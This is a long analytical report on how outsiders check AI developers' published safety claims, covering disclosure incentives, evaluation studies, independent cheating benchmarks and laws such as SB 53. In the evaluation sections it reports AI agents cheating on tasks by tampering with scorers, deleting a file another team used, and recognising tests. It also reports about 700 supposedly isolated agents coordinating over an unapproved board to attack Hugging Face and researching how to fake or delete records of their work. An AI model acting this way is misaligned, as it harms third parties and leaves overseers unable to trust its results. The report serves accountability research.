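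More pressure always reduces greenwash in this model, but it doesn't always produce more information. A company with a poor reputation that knows its own results well will tend to publish everything, because investors already expect failures and welcome a success. A company with a good reputation that is less sure of its results may "clam up", because it gains little from announcing a success that everybody expected and would lose a lot by admitting a failure. If companies have a 50% chance of knowing each result and the penalty for greenwash is severe, those whose activities succeed more than two-thirds of the time prefer silence.

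This could explain why Patten and Clarkson reached opposite results. Cleaner companies have more purely good news to publish but are more likely to keep quiet when the news is mixed, so they can disclose either more or less than dirtier ones overall. Lyon and Maxwell also note that major oil companies on average doubled the space they gave to the environment in their annual reports after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989. Under their model, closer scrutiny of the whole industry would explain the increase.

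AI developers could respond to criticism in the same way. If critics attack only the failures that companies disclose, careful developers have a reason to publish less. Critics can counter this by treating a missing result at least as harshly as a bad one. The model is also a reason to require companies to measure certain things, even if they needn't publish the results, because outsiders would then know the results exist.

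The model has limits as a guide to launch posts. Lyon and Maxwell assume that outsiders can verify everything a company discloses. Outsiders can often verify an emissions figure, but they can rarely verify a count of testing hours. The activist in the model also follows a fixed rule, whereas real critics choose their targets and sometimes get things wrong.

### The case for process measures

Hospitals provide the best argument for process claims. In 1966, the physician Avedis Donabedian divided the evidence on the quality of medical care into three kinds. Structure is what a hospital has, such as its staff and equipment. Process is what the staff do for patients, such as giving the right drug in time. Outcome is what happens to the patients, including whether they survive.

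Many of the process claims in AI announcements are closer to what Donabedian called structure than to what he called process. "Over 400 external testers" is like the number of nurses on a ward. A medical process measure is usually a rate, such as the share of eligible patients who received a treatment, which is far more informative.

Jonathan Mant argued in 2001 that process measures can detect differences in quality between hospitals with far fewer patients than outcome measures require. He and Nicholas Hicks had earlier made the same argument about heart attack treatment.

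Suppose 10% of eligible patients die without a certain drug, and the drug cuts that risk by a quarter. One hospital gives it to 90% of eligible patients and another to 70%. The first hospital's death rate is 10% × (1 − 0.25 × 0.9) = 7.75%, and the second's is 10% × (1 − 0.25 × 0.7) = 8.25%. The hospitals differ by 20 percentage points in how often they give the drug, but by only half a percentage point in their death rates.

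The number of patients needed at each hospital, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two hospitals' rates.

| What the researcher compares | First hospital | Second hospital | Patients needed at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients given the drug | 90% | 70% | About 60 |
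| Share of patients who die | 7.75% | 8.25% | About 46,000 |

If each hospital treats 500 such patients a year, the researcher could detect the difference in about six weeks using the process measure, but would need more than 90 years using death rates. Death rates also depend on how old and ill the patients were on arrival, so the researcher would have to adjust for both. The second hospital can also use the process measure to find out what to fix.

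This is a strong argument, and it applies to the worst AI risks, whose outcomes nobody can measure before release. But the hospital example relies on trials showing that certain drugs save lives, so a hospital that gives them to more patients is almost certainly providing better care. AI developers usually lack comparable evidence. Nobody has shown that another 1,000 hours of red-teaming prevents a known share of attacks, and hours of testing can vary far more in quality than doses of a drug.

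Some AI safeguards come closer to meeting this condition. If independent tests showed that a filter stops most attacks of a certain kind, the share of traffic that the filter checks would be a good process measure. The share of the model's work that Astra's monitor covers would be a more useful figure than the amount of computing the monitor uses.

The sample-size argument is also much weaker for behaviour that a developer can easily test many times. A hospital can't treat 46,000 extra patients to settle a question, but OpenAI ran more simulated coding tasks than that on both Astra and Sol. A developer that can run so many tests has little reason to report only its effort and not how often a model deceives users or follows planted instructions.

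Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen defended a different kind of claim, "aspirational talk", in a 2013 article. They argued that companies that announce ideals they don't yet meet can bring about real change, because employees, customers and critics then hold them to their word. On this view, critics who punish every failure to meet a stated ideal may encourage companies to promise only what they already do.

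Meta's promise to report where its evaluations fell short could work like this, since critics can now quote it whenever a report omits a failure. But aspirational talk works only if somebody holds the company to it, which is hard to do when the promise is just to be "responsible". xAI's 50% limit was specific enough for critics to quote, but xAI still did not keep to it. Bingler and colleagues' results for investor pressure fit this argument better than their results for companies that merely supported a framework.

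### What carries over to AI launches

Most of the environmental findings depend on records other than the company's own publicity. Companies supply the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory themselves, but the law requires them to report every year in a common format. Trucost used registers and national accounts from the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, Australia and Canada to work out which pollutants each business was likely to emit. No such register exists for most AI harms. Developers disclose some incidents, but outsiders can't look up how many times a given model deleted a customer's files or helped someone write malware.

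Clarkson's percentages therefore can't be applied to AI developers. Developers with weaker safety results may plausibly also rely more on soft claims, because such claims are easy to make whatever the results were. Testing this properly would require a measure of actual harm, and there are perhaps a dozen leading developers to compare, against the 191 companies in Clarkson's study. A developer might also write vaguely because its lawyers are cautious or its safety team is small.

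Marquis and Toffel's finding that the worst polluters are less selective in what they disclose is even less likely to apply to AI. Activists can identify a large polluter from its industry and size before it publishes anything. Outsiders often learn which AI model behaves worst from the developers' own reports, so a developer that conceals its results may also escape the scrutiny that would have made it disclose them. Open-weight models are an exception, since anyone can test them.

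The reasoning about partial disclosure applies better to AI announcements because it depends on incentives, not pollution data. Like companies that publish environmental reports, AI developers choose which results to include in the launch post, know more than their readers, and benefit from a good impression. The distinction between means and ends also applies directly.

Factories generally have no equivalent of evaluation awareness. The nearest environmental parallel is the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which software in the cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers exposed this by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, whereas a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

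## What outsiders found when they checked published safety claims

Researchers outside the AI companies have checked published safety claims by grading the evidence in the companies' documents, testing the claims on the product, examining the reasoning that leads from results to conclusions, or making their own measurements. A claim can do well in one check and badly in another, because a developer can document a poor test thoroughly or say something true without giving any evidence.

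Sometimes developers publish no safety test results for outsiders to check. The AI Agent Index, a project of researchers from Cambridge, MIT, Stanford and other universities, covers 30 leading AI agents, systems that act for a user, for instance by browsing the web. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026) reports that 25 of the agents had no published results from internal safety tests at the end of 2025, and 23 had none from third-party testing. Only four had their own system card.

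Leon Staufer, who led the update, said many developers focus on the underlying language model and disclose little about the agent built on it. But a result for one use of a model may not apply to another. For example, Claude Mythos 5 followed 0.41% of planted instructions while coding and 6.5% while browsing. Browser agents also had the biggest gaps in the Index, with no public information for 64% of the safety-related fields, compared with 43% for chat agents. Developers may have run tests for the blank fields, but customers have no published results to question.

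### Grading the evidence

The simplest check is whether the document supports the claim. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* did this for 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment, rating each on a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 Hugging Face model cards and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models on the same benchmarks.

| Claims | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
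|---|---|---|---|
| All 412 | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims only | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

Safety claims were the least verifiable kind. The overall figure is fairly precise, with an interval of 33.5% to 42.8%, but the 26.3% figure for safety claims is probably less precise. The percentages for safety claims are consistent with a sample of as few as 57, which would give the 26.3% a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

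These figures can't be used to grade OpenAI or Anthropic, because their system cards are far longer than most model cards on Hugging Face. The figures also describe the documents, not the models.

### Tracing the claims in the GPT-5 card

In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues (2026) inferred which requirements the claims in the GPT-5 system card were meant to satisfy, because OpenAI had not written the requirements down. Two of the researchers identified 74 claims and matched each one to a requirement. They then settled on a list of 22 requirements with a third expert, in about ten hours of meetings.

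They also distinguished between efforts, such as better filtering of personal information from the training data, and outcomes, such as a better result than earlier models. These correspond to process claims and outcome claims.

OpenAI's evidence was spread very unevenly:

| Requirement, as the researchers inferred it | Supporting claims |
|---|---|
| Have little or no chemical or biological ability | 29 |
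| Deceive users less often than earlier models | 8 |
| Flatter users less than earlier models | 5 |
| Make up facts less often than earlier models | 4 |
| Do better on health benchmarks than earlier models | 2 |
| Be fair | 1 |

The card made one claim about fairness, based on a single benchmark, and didn't define the term. OpenAI made only a process claim about emotional dependency, describing research it intended to do without giving any results.

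The number of claims is a poor measure of strength, because one good trial could be worth more than 29 weaker results. Safeguards supplied half of the evidence in the chemical and biological case, which is more revealing. Besides the safeguards, OpenAI offered only one assessment against a threshold for chemical risks, whereas for biological risks it also tested how much the model could help people. If the safeguards failed, the chemical case would rest on that one threshold assessment.

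Some of the requirements that Khuu and colleagues inferred are doubtful. They took OpenAI to be arguing that GPT-5 had little or no ability in biology and chemistry, but OpenAI treated the model as High capability in those fields and argued that its safeguards were good enough. They also inferred that GPT-5 should "maximize" its ability to improve itself, although OpenAI's framework treats that ability as a danger. Both mistakes are easy to make when a card reports results without first explaining what they were supposed to establish, but an outsider who gets the purpose wrong will also misjudge the evidence.

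### Testing claims on the product

Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, tried to disprove claims in the system cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They tested claims about self-harm and mental health, violent or harmful content, and fairness. Their method, LEST, starts from the developer's own statements, whereas most safety testing starts from a ready-made benchmark.

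| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate statements taken from the two cards | 178 |
| Safety claims among them | 56 |
| Claims that an outsider could test by prompting the model | 29 |
| Of those, claims that a standard benchmark covered | 17 |
| Covered claims for which refusal was the right test | 9 |
| Of those, claims with a confirmed counterexample | 6 |

Outsiders couldn't test 27 of the 56 claims by prompting the models. Of these, 18 concerned a model's internal behaviour or an evaluation that outsiders couldn't repeat, and 6 concerned one component, such as a filter, apart from the rest of the system. Outsiders could test 20 of Anthropic's 31 claims and 9 of OpenAI's 25. All of OpenAI's claims were about violent or harmful content and most of Anthropic's were about self-harm, so these counts don't show that Anthropic is twice as open.

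The benchmark was SORRY-Bench, a collection of 440 unsafe requests, from which the researchers chose 97. It covered the broad subject of every claim, but 12 of the 29 testable claims had no request that tested them. A developer could therefore report an excellent score in the "self-harm" category without having tested a particular promise about self-harm.

Opus 4.8 refused 94 of the 97 original requests and GPT-5.5 refused 93. The researchers then sent each model 1,836 altered versions. Three automatic classifiers judged the answers by majority vote and flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but appeared to comply with an altered one.

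Human reviewers confirmed only 19 of the flagged cases. In 159 others, the altered request no longer had the original's harmful purpose, so answering it was not wrong. In another 94, the model had not really given the help requested. Most of the rest were unclear, or the reviewers disagreed about them.

Automatic counts can mislead critics as well as developers. Across both models, the researchers could compare 3,417 altered requests with an original that the model had refused. The classifiers flagged about 9% of these as failures, but only about 0.6%, or one in 180, were confirmed. A critic who published the automatic count would have overstated the failure rate sixteenfold. The true rate could be somewhat higher than 0.6%, since nobody reviewed the answers that the classifiers had passed.

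"Six of nine claims contradicted" and "one failure in 180" describe the same results. The first sounds alarming because a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim that a model never does something. It is a poor guide to how often users would see the failure. Developers could avoid the problem by stating a failure rate instead of claiming that the model never fails.

Some counterexamples are also a debatable match for the claims they were used against. Anthropic had written that Opus 4.8 sometimes declines questions it could answer, but "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs", in a sentence about a social bias benchmark. Moshood and colleagues counted this claim as contradicted because the model listed ethnic slurs in reply to an altered request. The behaviour is bad, but Anthropic could fairly reply that its claim was about something else. The reviewers agreed only moderately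 on when refusal was the right test, scoring 0.457 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Outsiders also need to test the same version of the model that the developer tested. *Silent Updates* (2026) uses GPT-5 as an example. The system card gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but paying customers get versions with dates in their names, and the card doesn't show which dated versions those names refer to. If an outsider gets a different score, OpenAI could have measured badly or the outsider could have tested a different version.

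### Whether the results support the conclusion

Even an accurate test result may not support the conclusion a company draws from it. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) looked at how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that their models lacked dangerous abilities. The companies reported test scores and then stated that the model was below the danger level, usually without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion.

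The clearest case was OpenAI's o3, which matched or substantially beat human experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI observed that the fourth test was becoming too easy to be useful, but still concluded that o3 was below its threshold, though "on the cusp". Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but a less capable model can still be dangerous.

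One reader of the post defended these conclusions, arguing that benchmarks don't require the memory and continuous learning that real work does, so a model could beat experts on a test and still be of little practical use to a terrorist. That may well have been true of o3. But the companies had not made this argument in their reports, and it implies that the tests can't show much about whether a model is safe or dangerous.

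Stein-Perlman's second criticism was that companies often failed to bring out what their models could do. Testers call this "elicitation", and it includes giving the model suitable tools and enough attempts. He admitted that his examples were cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic comparison, but the differences were large:

| Test | First score | Score after a change in method |
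|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's test of AI research ability | About 0.15 | About 0.72, when Google counted several attempts |
| One set of Meta's hacking tests | 5% | 100%, when other researchers repeated it |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks | 0.21, by Anthropic | 0.51, by METR |

Extra attempts alone can make a difference as large as Google's. A model that succeeds on 15% of its attempts would succeed at least once in eight independent attempts about 73% of the time (1 − 0.85⁸ ≈ 0.73). This is only an illustration, because Google's score wasn't a simple success rate. Both ways of counting are valid, but a single attempt is a better guide to a model working alone, and several are better when someone can pick the best answer.

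The RE-Bench scores cast doubt on any claim that a new model is only slightly more capable than the last. Anthropic gave Sonnet 3.7 a score of 0.24, which was 0.03 higher than its score for Sonnet 3.6. METR's score for Sonnet 3.6 was 0.30 higher than Anthropic's, a gap ten times as large as the one Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic warned that its scores and METR's weren't directly comparable.

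The repeat also showed that Meta's model did not have dangerous hacking abilities. Meta's conclusion was right, but the test it cited couldn't support that conclusion. An outsider who judged only by the outcome would have missed the flaw, and the same method could have cleared a dangerous model.

Stein-Perlman found that by late August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had shifted to saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities, and that they relied on safeguards to prevent misuse. The main question was now how good those safeguards were. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence that their protections against misuse were robust, while Google had given almost no information and xAI's claims were dubious. None of the four had given a strong justification for its claims about preventing the theft of its models.

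The 2026 reports address some of this criticism. OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's refusal rates under attack, Google wrote a chapter on how well Gemini 4 Argon's safeguards work, and Anthropic said roughly how long Claude Fable 5's safeguards should withstand expert attackers.

But Stein-Perlman also wanted companies to say what would change their minds, and they have made much less progress on that. xAI came closest with a numerical limit on lying, which it has since dropped.

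Critics can examine a safety claim more closely when the developer publishes a more complete argument for it. Google published a "safety case" for Gemini 2.5 Pro on scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developer didn't intend. Google argued that to cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and an awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini lacked at least one of them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers, who had little contact with Google, examined this argument for about a day a week over three months.

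The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit, but found that it never defined "severe harm" or made clear whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether Google had used the case in deciding on the release.

The reviewers mainly objected to the premise about stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, though nobody had hidden anything. If a single change can do that much damage after passing ordinary checks, a misaligned model might not need exceptional stealth. This is a good objection, although an accident doesn't show that someone with bad intentions could get a harmful change approved. Their other example was weaker. A trading error cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, which is below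 the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm.

### Cheating rates across companies

Most of these checks start from what a developer has published, but independent testers can also take their own measurements, running the same test on every company's models. On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests with 17 benchmarks. One measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

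Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan used 25 scenarios in 11 environments and ran each variant five times. It tested 20 models, including these:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
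| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The four open-weight models in the test ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%.

The order near the top is less certain than it looks in the table. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to either GPT-6.2 Sol's or Gemini 4 Neon's. With only 25 scenarios, a single one can also change a model's score a lot. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, which is a very different problem from occasional cheating in all of them. But luck can't plausibly explain the gap between 4% and 50%.

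This kind of comparison was mostly missing from OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, where the company called it the world's most aligned model. The tracker gives that claim some support, but only on cheating and for a later version. The ranking is different for prompt injection, where Google's newest models were among the strongest. A developer could pick one of these rankings for a launch post and truthfully say that an independent company had put its model near the top.

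Many conclusion claims depend on tests of dangerous abilities, and models also cheat on these tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A model that cheats may appear to have an ability when it has only exploited a flaw in the test. CyberScoop described models that searched the internet for solutions, attacked unrelated systems and probed the evaluation software for the answer.

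Estimates of how often models cheat on benchmarks vary widely. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, examined 22 models on 23 hacking tasks for the security company Dreadnode and found cheating in 37.1% of the successful runs. Excluding those runs lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. An earlier American government audit of Cybench, a standard hacking benchmark, found cheating in only 0.3% of its logs. The audits used different conditions and counted different things, so the gap doesn't show a hundredfold rise in cheating, but it does mean that readers can't correct a published score by applying a typical cheating rate.

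Cheating on a test makes a model look more capable than it is. This error is usually on the safe side when a developer claims that the model is below a danger level, but it would mislead customers if the developer claimed that the model is good at defending software.

### Who paid, who had access and who could publish

A tester from another organisation may still depend on the developer. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) checked how openly 20 evaluation reports described such matters. The reports came from developers and outside testers and dated from 2023 to early 2025. The paper scored each report from 0 to 2 on nine separate points, depending on how fully the report covered each one.

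The reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what the testers had evaluated, but only 0.35 for the access and resources the testers had. They averaged 0.15 for "integrity", which covers how the testers were chosen and who paid them, and only three of the 20 said anything about this. All the reports from METR, Apollo Research and the British institute scored zero on it, so outside testers were no better than the companies at disclosing this information. These scores measure disclosure and don't imply that anyone had a conflict of interest.

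Some testers now disclose much more.

| Tester | Who paid | Access | Who could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, for its tracker | Gray Swan, which also sells private tests to AI developers | It runs new releases on its own private test items | Gray Swan, which says it publishes every result |
| METR, on OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | No payment from OpenAI, but about $400,000 in free use of its models | Six days at OpenAI, with records that OpenAI supplied | METR, with redactions by OpenAI |
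| METR, on GPT-5.6 Sol | No payment, but free use of the model | Under a non-disclosure agreement | METR, after OpenAI approved the text |
| UK AI Security Institute, on Claude Fable 5 | The British government | A brief test of the safeguards | Anthropic printed the institute's account in its system card |

Gray Swan has commercial ties to several of the companies it ranks. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI also sponsored $300,000 in prizes for one of its competitions. These ties give Gray Swan a reason to avoid offending the companies, but a Google model came last in the cheating test, which is some evidence that Gray Swan didn't favor them. Gray Swan publishes its data for free but keeps the test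 items private so that developers can't train on them, which also prevents other researchers from repeating the tests exactly.

METR's visit to OpenAI produced a finding that nobody could have reached by sending prompts to a finished product. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated through an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

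OpenAI set the dates covered by the investigation, which excluded earlier incidents in training and the company's own response. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions about the data, and gave them fuller records. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. That statement is useful because readers can't see what is missing, but it also shows how much the investigation depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

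Testers can also receive money indirectly, through donations from AI companies' employees. Transluce, a non-profit tester, received 6% of its 2025 revenue from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. These donations came without conditions. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations. It wrote the policy to meet AEF-1, a standard for independent testing from the AI Evaluator Forum.

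Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the AEF-1 standard is too weak. He objects that its check on employment misses people who recently worked for a developer or are waiting for a job offer from one. He also points out that the standard can't deal with testers' concerns about future access. A tester who writes a harsh report may worry about not being invited to test the next model, even if the developer never threatens anything. Disclosure lets readers see a donation figure like 32% and allow for it, but it does little about a tester's hope of being invited back.

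Tests on public products avoid this problem, as do tests on downloaded weights, such as the American government's evaluation of DeepSeek. But these tests can't show what happened inside the company, so readers also need checks that do.

### When the model recognises the test

Using an outside tester doesn't help if the model behaves differently because it knows it is being tested (evaluation awareness). Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of the test tasks and behaves perfectly on them, but misbehaves at a rate *r* on the others. The tester will measure a misbehaviour rate of *m* = (1 − *a*) × *r*, so the rate in ordinary use would be *r* = *m* / (1 − *a*).

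| Share of test tasks recognised | True rate compared with the measured rate |
|---|---|
| 2.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding simulation) | 1.03 times |
| 9.6% (GPT-6 Astra in the same simulation) | 1.11 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 95% | 20 times |

On these assumptions, awareness would hardly affect OpenAI's comparison of its two models. Astra's rate of serious flags would rise from 0.063% to 0.070% and Sol's from 0.135% to 0.139%, so Astra's would still be about half of Sol's.

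But the assumptions may be too favourable. The 9.6% includes only awareness that appeared in Astra's written reasoning. Tasks that offer a tempting chance to misbehave may also look the most artificial. A model that recognised only those tasks as tests could avoid nearly all the misbehaviour, even if they were a small share of the total.

Awareness of being tested can be much more common in tests built to provoke misbehaviour, as Apollo Research saw with Astra. When it is, a low rate of misbehaviour is very weak evidence of safety.

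A model can recognise a new test by its style, even if the test items were kept private. The best comparison is with the model's behaviour in real work, and developers have most of those records. OpenAI's coding simulation used real tasks, which gave it an advantage over many outside tests.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that a program would score them, and they focused on that. METR found that they researched how to fake or delete records of their own work because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had got the answer. A user who asked the same agents for help with an ordinary task might never have seen such behaviour, so the true rate of misbehaviour isn't necessarily higher than the measured one.

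### When a safety score measures general ability

A test can be honest and well run, and the model can take it at face value, but the score may still reveal little about safety. In a 2024 paper, Richard Ren and colleagues used the word "safetywashing" for presenting improvements in general capability as progress in safety. They proposed a way to detect it:

1. Run many models on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and combine the results into one capability score for each model.
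2. Run the same models on a safety test.
3. Calculate how closely the two rankings match.

They measured the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. For *n* models, it is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models finish in the same order on both tests, except that the third and fourth swap places. Then Σ*d*² = 2 and *ρ* = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A safety test with a correlation that high ranks the models in nearly the same order as a mathematics exam might.

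Ren and colleagues found that general capability correlates highly with scores on several well-known safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Such a benchmark is still useful, since users benefit from fewer false answers whatever the cause. But a developer can't cite a higher score as evidence that its safety work succeeded if any more capable model would have scored higher too. The same increase in capability may also make the model more dangerous, for instance by making it better at hacking.

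"Safety washing" also has a looser meaning. In the University of Cambridge's account of the AI Agent Index, Staufer uses "a weaker form of safety washing" to describe developers disclosing much more about what their agents can do than about how safe they are. A company could do this without publishing any safety score.

By Ren's standard, claims about factual accuracy, such as the 40% improvement OpenAI reported for GPT-4, deserve the most suspicion. Claims about cheating seem less open to Ren's objection. According to CyberScoop, the UK AI Security Institute found that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability, and its researchers suspected that training methods were responsible. If that also holds for Gray Swan's scenarios, the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% probably comes more from differences in training than in capability.

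## When the law can hold a developer to its safety statements

A court can order a company to hand over internal records, so it could check a claim such as OpenAI's 5,000 hours of red-teaming. Everyone else has to take that claim on trust, including outside testers, who can use only the model and what the developer publishes. But whoever sues usually has to show first that the statement was specific enough to be false. American courts treat general praise as "puffery", on the assumption that no sensible buyer or investor relies on it. A specific factual claim can make a company liable if it was false or misleading and mattered to the audience.

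### Puffery and specific claims

In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected a suit by investors in Cigna, a health insurer that regulators had punished for failures in its Medicare plans. The company had told investors that it had "established policies and procedures" to comply with the rules. The court found such statements too generic for a reasonable investor to rely on. These statements were process claims. A developer that writes only that it "rigorously tested" a model would have a similar defence.

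A published safety record is harder to dismiss as puffery. After an explosion killed 29 miners at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in 2010, investors sued over what the company had told them about safety. Massey had published its rate of injuries that made workers miss work, and the investors alleged that the true rate was higher. In 2012, a federal judge in West Virginia rejected Massey's argument that its safety statements were puffery and let the case go ahead. The judge didn't decide whether Massey had misled anyone, and its new owner later settled for $265 million.

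The legal distinction between vague and specific claims is different from the distinction between process and outcome claims. A developer can make a specific claim about its process, or a claim about outcomes that is too vague to test.

| Statement | Type of claim | How an American court would probably see it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra is "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" | Conclusion | Puffery |
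| Astra is "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks | Outcome without a figure | Arguable, since "significantly" has no fixed meaning |
| OpenAI completed "5,000 hours of red-teaming" on GPT-5 | Process | A fact, false if nobody worked the hours |
| Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol | Outcome | A fact that OpenAI must be able to support |
| Claude Fable 5 is "safe for general use" | Conclusion | An opinion, which can mislead if Anthropic lacked a proper basis for it |

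The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, also requires companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before publishing them. If an advertiser writes "tests prove" or "studies show", the FTC's 1984 policy statement on substantiation requires it to have "at least the advertised level of substantiation". An advertiser that cites tests must therefore have tests that support the claim, even if a weaker claim would have required less evidence.

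In 2025, the FTC took action against Workado, a company that advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found that the detector was 53% accurate on general text. Workado's evidence came from a narrower kind of writing, so it did not support the claim as customers would have understood it.

Anthropic's statement that 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak was literally true, but most of the testers had attacked Opus 4.8, and a customer reading Fable 5's launch post could easily think they had attacked Fable 5. The FTC judges an advertisement by the impression it leaves on a reasonable consumer, so a caveat deep in a system card might not be enough to correct that impression.

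### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of the most powerful models and asks more of those with over $500 million in annual revenue. When one of these large developers releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report at the same time or earlier. As the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains, the report must cover:

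1. The developer's assessments of catastrophic risk under its own safety framework.
2. The results of those assessments.
3. The involvement of any third-party evaluators.
4. Other steps the developer took to follow the framework.

A system card can serve as the report if it contains this information. The law therefore requires both process claims and outcome claims, and many launch posts don't include both. But it doesn't specify which tests developers must run, or require them to report a baseline or the number of cases. Developers can also redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to another law firm, ZwillGen.

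The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers can't make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks, either. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The ban wouldn't cover OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 was more factual, or Anthropic's results for conversations about self-harm.

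The ban exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A statement must meet both conditions, so an honest belief based on a careless test would not be enough. Lawmakers added this exception when they amended the bill, and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

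SpaceXAI may already have broken the timing rule. It launched Grok 4.5 on July 8, but the model card is dated July 14. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports the Midas Project's argument that SpaceXAI may have broken California law over its transparency reporting.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53 but gives developers less time to report serious incidents. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, written when both laws were still bills, gives the deadlines as 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

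The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of such models for breaking the act. The code's main addition concerns conclusion claims. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly for the code, OpenAI promises to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and when that justification "may no longer hold", and to consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. A critic would find this reasoning very useful, but signatories send their full reports to the Commission's AI Office and don't have to publish them.

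Federal law could still change when a developer can be held to its safety statements. In March 2026, the White House recommended overriding state AI laws but did not propose federal requirements for safety frameworks, as Gallagher notes. In June, OpenAI proposed writing recent and pending state laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

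### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The company wrote in the introduction to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it was treating the model as High capability in cybersecurity and "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project alleged that one of the required safeguards was missing.

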